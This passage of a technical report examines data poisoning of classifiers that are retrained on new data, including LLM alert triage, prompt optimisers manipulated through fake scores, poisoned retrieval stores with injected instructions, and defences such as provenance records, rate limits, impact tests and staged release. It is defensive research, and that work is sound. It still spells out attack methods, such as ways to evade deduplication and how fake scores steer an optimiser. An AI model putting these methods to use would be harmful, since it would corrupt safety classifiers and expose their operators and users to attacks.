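Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small language models to judge alerts about suspicious programs on a company's computers. They invented 1,000 alerts, 850 of them benign, and added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all mislabelled as benign, or 9% of the combined set. Both poisoned models judged all of Alice's malicious alerts in the test to be benign. The Llama model made this mistake on 20% of them when trained on clean data, and the Qwen model on 71%.

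Karlsen and Eilertsen describe this as a hidden bias in favour of one user, but the poisoned models may simply have called every alert benign. Before fine-tuning, Qwen judged 17.3% of the ordinary test alerts correctly and never called Alice's malicious alerts benign. After poisoning, both models judged 82.7% correctly. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the untuned model called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert benign. The paper doesn't report how the poisoned models judged other users' malicious alerts, so its results don't rule this out. If the poisoned models did call everything benign, an operator would soon notice that they never raised an alarm.

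The attacker in this scenario also publishes a finished model and persuades a security team to adopt it. An outsider who could only generate logs would first need an analyst or labelling model to make 100 wrong decisions in the outsider's favour.

### Poisoned instructions

An attacker can sometimes poison a language model without changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. When an operator uses the model as a classifier, its verdicts also depend on written instructions and on any past cases it uses. Anthropic's European report says that some of the company's classifiers are prompted, so their operators can update them by rewriting the instructions.

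Some developers use one language model to rewrite another's instructions. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this. They used GPT-4.1 as a general assistant, starting with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." In each round, the assistant answered ten queries and a separate program scored the answers for helpfulness. An optimiser, also GPT-4.1, then read the results and rewrote the assistant's instructions to improve the score.

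After each of 50 rounds, Zhao and colleagues measured how often the assistant complied with a separate set of harmful requests. It complied with 7% to 8% at the start. The table gives the difference between that starting rate and the highest rate in any later round.

| What the attacker did | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Sent only harmful queries | −2 percentage points |
| Replaced the helpfulness scores with scores for harmfulness | +48 |
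| Sent harmful queries with fake scores written into them | +23 |
| Did the same, with harmful queries making up 10% of the total | +10 |
| Wrote fake scores into queries that the operator had marked off with tags | +7 |

Harmful queries alone made the assistant slightly safer because the optimiser responded by instructing it to refuse them. Adding fake scores to the queries worked because the optimiser treated those scores as real feedback. The attacker tested the assistant to find which queries were likely to produce a harmful answer, then gave those a score of 10 and the others 0. Tags around each query helped the optimiser distinguish the attacker's text from the real scores.

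The choice of score mattered almost as much as the fake scores. When the operator scored answers for correctness instead of helpfulness, harmful queries alone raised compliance by 18 points, and adding fake scores raised it by 48. Zhao and colleagues ran each test only once, and taking the highest of 50 rounds tends to exaggerate the increase, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

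An attacker might do the equivalent of faking a score in a log classifier by writing in a conversation that an analyst has reviewed the account and found nothing wrong. This line could influence later verdicts if the operator used a language model to rewrite the classifier's instructions based on old conversations. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company may see only the overall results of the optimisation because its customers' queries are private. In that case, probably nobody would read the planted line.

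### Poisoned past cases

An operator can also give a classifier a store of past cases to consult. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for network traffic. Its store held 2,000 cases, 200 for each of ten types of traffic. For every new connection, the system found the five most similar cases and showed them to a language model, which chose the connection's type.

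The researchers poisoned the store by adding copies of attack records labelled "benign". They measured the detector's F1 score, averaged over the ten types, on 499 new connections. Their defence moved a case down the list if its content looked unlike that of other cases with the same label.

| Poisoned cases added, relative to the original 2,000 | F1 without defence | F1 with defence |
|---|---|---|
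| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The researchers report that, at the highest rate, the defended system recovered 57% of its clean performance while the undefended system kept 62%, so the defence did slightly more harm than good. The detector was also weak to begin with. A conventional decision-tree classifier scored 0.678 on the same connections.

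Adding one or two poisoned cases had no effect on the F1 score. They could still do harm, because an average over 499 connections could miss an attack aimed at a single future case. If the language model follows the majority of the five cases it sees, an attacker needs only three close matches with the wrong label, which is 0.15% of a store of 2,000.

Apurba and colleagues also planted instructions in a stored case. The language model changed its answer to the attacker's choice 0.6% to 2.4% of the time, depending on the wording, when it saw that case with four clean ones, and 35% to 55% of the time when it saw only the poisoned case. Consulting several cases may protect a log classifier less than it did in this experiment, because someone who runs hundreds of similar conversations could be the source of all five past cases most like the next one.

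These cases would still need the wrong label, which a single mistake could provide if an operator automatically stores the classifier's verdicts. The first conversation that the classifier wrongly clears becomes a precedent for the second, much as a wrong pseudo-label shifts the decision boundary for the next input. The operator can correct a store more easily than a trained model, though, because deleting a bad case removes it from the next decision without retraining. The operator must also recheck later verdicts that relied on the deleted case.

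## Checks on new data and on the updated classifier

An operator can delete a bad case only after finding it, and can recheck later verdicts only with a record of the cases each one was based on. Poisoned training data raises the same problem on a larger scale. Most checks on an update therefore require the operator to start keeping records when an input arrives, before anyone suspects poisoning.

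### Recording where inputs come from

A useful record for each training example lists the account that sent the input, the time, the rule that selected it for training and the source of the label. If a language model wrote the example, the record also gives the reference it worked from. In the rapid-response experiments by Huang and colleagues, 18 poisoned references produced about 60 training examples. An operator who identified one of the 18 could use these records to find its three or four variants, then check everything else the same account had sent.

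*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco updates the classifiers that screen prompts for its customers. Cisco keeps a table of each prompt's origin, labels and classifier scores, along with the text patterns it matches.

Records that link training data to people make poisoned examples easier to remove, but they don't prevent poisoning. After removing a poisoned example, the operator also has to retrain from a version of the classifier that was not trained on it. If privacy rules require the operator to delete the links after a few months, the operator can no longer trace older poisoned examples.

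### Limits on each account

An operator who knows where inputs come from can limit how many each account contributes. If an attacker has k accounts, the limit is c inputs per account, and everyone else contributes N inputs, the attacker's share of the new data is at most

kc / (kc + N).

The table assumes that 10,000 other users contribute one input each. Without a limit, the attacker sends 5,000 inputs in total.

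| Attacker's accounts | No limit | Five per account | One per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 33% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 33% | 9.1% |

The limit works very well against an attacker with one account and poorly against an attacker with a thousand. To have more influence, the attacker needs more accounts rather than more inputs, so the limit protects the classifier only if accounts are expensive. The spammers who voted "not spam" at a large webmail provider already had huge numbers of compromised accounts.

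An operator could apply the limit to something harder to obtain in large numbers, such as a payment card or a verified organisation. Hijacked accounts may still get around the limit, because they belong to real customers. The operator could also treat accounts that behave alike as one source, but an attacker can make them behave differently.

Strict limits also discard useful data. If only one person has found a new jailbreak, a limit of one input per account leaves the classifier with a single example. A large company that sends thousands of varied, legitimate prompts through one account would have almost no influence on what the classifier learns about its work.

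Limits should apply to each new batch as well as to the whole training set. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) point out that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. That may not be true of a single batch. In their image experiments, a corrupted batch also made the model worse at classes it learned before and after that batch, but the same corrupted images didn't affect the other classes when they trained on all the data together.

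### Removing near-duplicates

Attackers often repeat themselves, so removing near-duplicates can be an easy way to weaken an attack. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 copies of a dictionary raised the spam score of a rare word from 0.09 to 0.91. If the operator had kept one copy, the score would have risen to only 0.17.

An attacker who expects near-duplicate messages to be removed can vary them. If each of 202 messages contains a different random half of the dictionary, each word still appears in about 101 of them, and its score again reaches about 0.91. Any two messages share only about a third of their combined words, so a rule that removes messages with 90% overlap would keep them all. A lower threshold would remove them, but it might also remove genuine variants of a new attack, which the classifier needs as examples to recognise later ones.

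### Reading inputs at random

Random review of passed inputs can find attacks that set off no alarm, and attackers can influence the draw only by sending more inputs.

Passed traffic can contain many attacks even when reviewers find none in a random sample. If they read n passed inputs and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 3/n of passed traffic. That limit is 1% for 300 inputs and 0.1% for 3,000. A service that passes a million inputs a day could be under the 0.1% limit and still pass nearly 1,000 attacks a day.

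Random review can work better on the training set itself. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the operator's 3,000 supposed jailbreaks included up to 60 harmless prompts. If there were 60, someone who read 150 of the 3,000 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since an exam question labelled as a jailbreak is easy to spot. However, Lan and colleagues' attack on TikTok succeeded with five poisoned apps in a training set of about 32,800. Someone who checked 300 of those apps at random would have had less than a 5% chance of finding a poisoned one.

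A human reviewer also has to recognise the poison. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images when the attacker had altered the content slightly and left the labels correct. A product's name added to a real jailbreak might look just as innocent.

### Comparing labels from different sources

Asking two independent sources to label each input prevents many wrong labels. If each source is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, one source alone will mislabel about 500 of 10,000 inputs, but both will be wrong on only about 25. The sources will also disagree on about 950 inputs, which the operator must either pay someone to settle or leave out. New kinds of attack probably make up a large part of these disputed inputs, so leaving them out defeats much of the purpose of updating.

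This calculation does not hold if the sources make the same mistakes, as related antivirus engines do. Swanda and colleagues combine labels from several language models with human labels, matches to known attack patterns and the labels that came with the data. People review a sample to check whether the automated labels are drifting from human judgement.

They also argue that the error rate among benign labels has to be lower than the false positive rate the operator wants. Suppose the target is 0.1%, but 0.5% of the prompts labeled benign in a test set are really attacks. A perfect classifier would flag those prompts, so its measured false positive rate would be five times the target. An operator who adjusted the classifier to pass the test would be training it to let attacks through.

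### Rejecting inputs that reduce accuracy

The operator can test an input by training on it and seeing how the classifier changes, rather than by judging whether the input looks suspicious. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind along with their attacks on SpamBayes, and later called it "reject on negative impact".

1. The operator draws a small training set and a separate quiz set from trusted mail with known labels.
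2. The operator trains one filter on the small training set and another on the same set plus the new message.
3. Both filters classify the quiz set, and the operator compares how much spam and how much legitimate mail each gets right.
4. The operator repeats this with other draws and averages the differences.
5. If the new message lowers either result much more than ordinary messages do, the operator rejects it.

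Barreno and colleagues used three pairs of training and quiz sets, with 100 messages in each set. They put the cut-off three standard deviations below the median effect of ordinary messages. They then tested the defence on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1% of the training set.

| Attack | Mail under attack classified as legitimate, no defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
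| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, half the target's words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all the target's words guessed | 0% | 21% |

The first three rows cover all legitimate mail, and the last two cover only the messages the attacker wanted to block. The defence rejected every dictionary attack message. It rejected only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them.

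The check also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Without an attack, this lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Training on some ordinary messages apparently hurts the filter more than it helps.

The defence mostly fails against focused attacks because the quiz set is unlikely to contain anything similar to the one message the attacker wants to block. It can also miss inputs that do harm only in combination. Suppose each poisoned message causes the filter to block one more legitimate message in 10,000, and these effects add up. Testing the effect of one poisoned message on 100 quiz messages would almost never reveal a change, but 500 poisoned messages would together cause the filter to block 5% of legitimate mail.

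An operator could instead test all the inputs from one account or one day together. This would reveal combined effects and require fewer tests, but an attacker could spread the inputs over many accounts and days. The quiz set would still need to contain the kind of input the attacker is trying to affect.

Training so many filters is slow. Barreno and colleagues' unoptimised version increased training time by two orders of magnitude, even for a simple word-counting program. When Anthropic tested rapid response, making a new prompt classifier took 30 to 40 minutes. At 35 minutes each, testing 900 references one after another would take about 22 days.

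The method may also slow learning about genuine attacks. If a new kind of spam resembles legitimate mail, adding a correctly labelled example may make the filter worse on the quiz set. The defence would then reject a message the filter needs to learn from. Barreno and colleagues recognised this risk but did not measure it.

### Early filters for online learning

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, tested three rules for discarding harmful examples without training a separate classifier for each example. They applied the rules to a linear classifier that learned from one example at a time. The attacker knew each rule but couldn't alter the clean data the operator had used to calculate it.

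The simplest rule rejected any example whose list of feature values was too large overall. In theory, an attacker could always get past it and quickly move the classifier close to a chosen target. A better rule rejected examples too far from the average for their label. The most effective, called Slab, measured this distance only along the line between the benign and malicious averages. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the two averages, and μ_y is the average for the example's own label, Slab keeps an example x when

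|(μ₁ − μ₀) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ.

The rule accepts examples that differ from the average in ways that don't distinguish the classes, but rejects those that lie much nearer to or further from the other class than usual. Lowering τ makes the rule stricter. When attackers supplied 10% of the stream, errors were usually lowest if the rule kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter rules discarded too much of what the classifier needed to learn.

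The difficulty of the task also mattered. Wang and colleagues constructed two tasks in which an attacker could add one example for every ten clean ones, and assumed the weakest rule in both. In the easy task, which had a single feature, the attacker could cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the harder task, the classifier could learn about only one of 10,000 features from each clean example, and the attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. A prompt classifier may be closer to the harder task because it has to learn about highly varied content, but nobody has tested this with Slab or the other rules.

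They also analysed correct labelling as a defence. In theory, it can stop an attack completely or hardly slow it, depending on whether the attacker can find correctly labelled examples that push the classifier in the desired direction.

Also in 2019, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González tried rejecting any example whose label had a very low probability under the current classifier (*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*). They tested this on handwritten digits with an attack that raised the error rate between sixes and nines from 12% to 25%. Rejecting examples whose label had a probability below 10% stopped the attack.

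This rule could be a serious mistake for a misuse classifier. Suppose a jailbreak gets through because the classifier assigns it only a 2% probability of being malicious, and an analyst later finds it and labels it malicious. The rule would discard this correctly labeled example because the classifier assigned that label such a low probability. Collinge and colleagues acknowledged that a strict cut-off makes a classifier less able to adapt to drift.

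Their other defence combined a fast learner with a slow one. Before an attack, the fast learner had 92% of the weight in the combined verdict. Poison damaged it first, and as its results on 200 clean digits got worse, its weight gradually fell to 8%. Its weight rose again after it recovered. This defence depends on a clean test set that still resembles current traffic. If it doesn't, the operator may give more weight to the slow learner just when the fast one has correctly learned about a new attack.

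### Cleaning with a few verified examples

SAGE, a recent method from Han and colleagues, starts with a few training examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. It then looks for other examples that resemble the poisoned ones.

A neural network trained on a separate collection of images converts every image into a list of numbers. SAGE measures the similarity s between an unverified image x and each verified image j. It then estimates the probability that x is poisoned as

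p(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · s(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · s(x, j)),

where gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The constant τ determines how much the closest matches dominate. The operator removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5.

Suppose there are 20 clean and two poisoned verified images, and τ is 10. An unverified image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned image and 0.6 to each of the other 21. Its estimated probability of being poisoned is about 0.51, so the operator removes it. If the highest similarity were 0.85, the probability would be about 0.40, and the image would stay.

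In their main tests, Han and colleagues used SAGE with 22 verified images to clean a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of which were poisoned. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500. It removed 1.5% to 2% of the training set, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were harmless. After the cleaning, the attacks, each aimed at one chosen image, succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Another defence reduced one of these attacks to the same success rate but discarded about 40% of the training set.

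SAGE was less effective against attacks that make a classifier respond to a hidden pattern. It reduced the success rate of one such attack from 91% to 13%, but of another only from 94% to 46%. SAGE also removed several times as many harmless images when the researchers picked the clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class.

Someone must first find the two poisoned examples that the method needs. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and inspectors recognise only 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to inspect about 1,400 images on average to find two. An expert might recognise more by spending longer on each image. After a known attack, an operator may already have the examples, and the method could then help find the rest.

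Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and not against attackers who try to evade it, for instance by making their poisoned images less similar to one another. An operator who finds one poisoned jailbreak could search for others that resemble it, but it is uncertain whether 22 verified prompts would be enough.

### Testing the new version

Some poison will get through these checks, so the operator also has to test the retrained classifier. Operators often make a test set by holding back a random part of the training data, but if that data contains mislabelled inputs, the test set does too. For example, if a harmless exam question is labelled as a jailbreak, the test counts it as an error when a classifier correctly allows the question. A poisoned classifier that has learned the attacker's rule would flag the question and so appear to do better.

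The test set should therefore come from somewhere the attacker can't reach, and someone should check its labels. Keeping it up to date is as difficult as updating the stored traffic used to test worm signatures, because new traffic can contain poisoned examples.

Overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack even if the test set is clean. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 0.4% of benign prompts, or about 40 in a random test of 10,000. The standard deviation is about 6, so counts between 34 and 46 are common. An attacker then poisons the classifier so that it blocks 98% of benign prompts on one topic, which makes up 0.1% of benign use.

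About ten of the 10,000 test prompts concern that topic, and the poisoned classifier blocks nearly all of them. This raises the expected number of false positives from 40 to 50. Even without poisoning, a random test set would produce 50 or more false positives about 7% of the time, so the operator has little reason to investigate.

A random test of 100,000 prompts would make the increase clearer, because the number of false positives would rise from about 400 to 498, with a standard deviation of about 20. But the operator would see only that the false positive rate had risen from 0.4% to 0.5%. Ordinary retraining can cause changes of that size, and the operator couldn't tell from the total which prompts accounted for the increase.

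### Testing groups separately

The operator can learn much more from the original 10,000 test prompts by collecting 20 on each of 500 topics. The classifier would block about 19 or 20 of the prompts on the poisoned topic, while the chance of it blocking three or more on an unaffected topic would be less than 1 in 10,000. An operator who investigated every topic with at least three false positives would almost certainly find the attack and would rarely investigate an unaffected topic.

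Detecting smaller effects requires larger groups of prompts. If poisoning made the classifier block 10% of a topic instead of 98%, a test with 20 prompts would produce at least three false positives only about a third of the time.

The operator has to choose the groups before the test, partly because a random sample contains too few prompts about any rare topic. Choosing them afterwards also makes chance results look meaningful. If an operator divides 10,000 random prompts into 1,000 groups of ten, about 39 groups will contain at least one false positive, and so appear to have a false positive rate of 10% or more, even if the classifier treats every group alike.

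Attackers can choose a group that isn't on the operator's list. The list should therefore cover the groups that attackers have most reason to target or whose blocking would do the most harm, such as competitors' names, particular languages and professional subjects. It should also include formats, since Huang and colleagues were able to block almost every prompt in a chosen format. Keeping part of the list secret and changing it between updates would make it harder to avoid. Poisoning can also affect related subjects, so a test on one topic may reveal an attack on a neighbouring one.

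The operator can look for unexpected groups of blocked prompts by running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same prompts and reading those that only the new version blocks. The operator might notice that ten of them mention the same company, but a shared writing style would be harder to notice. The operator should then test any suspected group on fresh prompts to rule out chance.

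The same approach can reveal new false negatives if the groups are types of attack. It is much less useful against poison that makes the classifier pass any prompt containing a secret phrase, because the operator would have to guess the phrase.

### Releasing an update in stages

Cisco replaces a classifier in five main stages. Swanda and colleagues describe how it runs several fixed versions side by side, so that a new one can't change what existing customers get.

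1. The new version judges a selected set of stored prompts.
2. Security analysts and the classifier's developers compare its verdicts with those of the current version, and fix systematic errors.
3. The new version runs in shadow mode, which means it judges inputs in the live service but its verdicts don't affect customers.
4. Staff check for changes in the false positive rate, the share of attacks caught and the total number of inputs flagged.
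5. Customers move to the new version gradually, and Cisco can return them to the old one.

Shadow mode tests the classifier on what people are doing now, including legitimate uses that nobody thought to put in the test set. It uses extra computing, and customers may not allow staff to read their prompts. When they don't, Cisco uses synthetic prompts or ones it collected earlier. Shadow mode also can't test the classifier against attacks that nobody is sending yet, so a patient attacker can wait until after the release.

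Gradual release limits the damage from poison that the checks miss. On a service with ten million benign prompts a day, the attack in the example above would make the classifier block about 9,800 of them. If only 1% of traffic used the new version, it would block about 98. Some affected users might complain in time to stop the wider release, but they would be so few that the operator could easily overlook the pattern.

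Rolling back to the previous version quickly stops the false positives, but it also reopens whatever gap the update had closed. If the operator leaves the poison in the training data, the next version will learn from it again. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each batch and testing it after training. If the test detects poison, the operator restores the saved version and leaves out that batch.

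Restoring the previous version of the classifier won't fully repair an attack spread over many updates, because that version may contain poison too. The operator also needs older versions, and must decide how much legitimate learning to lose by returning to one. Records of where inputs came from can help identify the last version that learned nothing from the attacker.

Swanda and colleagues give no measurements of how often Cisco's process catches a bad update. The process is meant mainly to avoid accidental disruption to customers, and they don't test it against deliberate poisoning.

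### Speed against scrutiny

Swanda and colleagues say that Cisco's staged process for updating a model takes several days to weeks. During that time, a jailbreak that someone has already found keeps working. Let A be the harm it does per day, B the harm that a poisoned release would do, p the chance that an update is poisoned, and q the share of poisoned updates that the extra checks would stop. Delaying the release by d days is worthwhile if

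p × q × B > d × A.

For example, suppose a jailbreak produces 200 harmful answers a day, and the operator considers each as bad as ten wrongly blocked prompts. Delaying an update by one day is then as bad as wrongly blocking 2,000 prompts. A poisoned update would wrongly block 9,800 prompts a day for a week before anyone fixed it, or 68,600 in total. If a day of extra checks would stop 80% of poisoned updates, the delay is worthwhile only when more than about 3.6% of updates are poisoned.

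Operators see jailbreaks regularly, but nobody has published a confirmed case of an outsider poisoning a prompt classifier through rapid response. This favours fast updating, especially if the jailbreak gives many people access to dangerous information. Wrongly blocked prompts are annoying, but operators can usually correct those mistakes, whereas they can't take back an answer that has helped someone make a weapon. Swanda and colleagues also want to block new attacks before they become widely available.

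The case for delay is that an attacker can create the urgency by submitting a poisoned jailbreak of a new kind, and each reference has the most influence when the kind is new. False positives on a small topic may also last much longer than a week if nobody looks for them. In the example, if they lasted ten weeks, the delay would be worthwhile even if only about 0.4% of updates were poisoned.

Releasing updates less often also gives attackers less information. An attacker who needs to see each new version before preparing the next batch gets 52 attempts a year against a weekly update and 12 against a monthly one. Barreno and colleagues thought operators couldn't remove all such feedback, but limiting it would make attackers work harder.

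Operators can avoid part of this trade-off by releasing a narrow fix first. When Cisco learns of a new attack, its analysts can write a rule that blocks particular text patterns. They check the rule against every stored prompt and release it while the classifier is still in training. Such a rule is easier to inspect than a retrained network, and removing it restores the earlier behaviour. But it may miss altered versions of the attack, as Peng and colleagues found with text-pattern filters. The attacker may also have planted the pattern it blocks.

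Checks also differ in how long they take. Anthropic needed one to two hours to evaluate its retrained classifier, and testing it on 10,000 more prompts, divided into groups, would probably add little time. Human review of random samples and shadow running take longer. An operator facing a serious jailbreak could run the automatic tests first, then release the new version to a small part of the traffic while the slower checks continue. There is much less reason to release an update before all the checks are complete if it only improves general accuracy.
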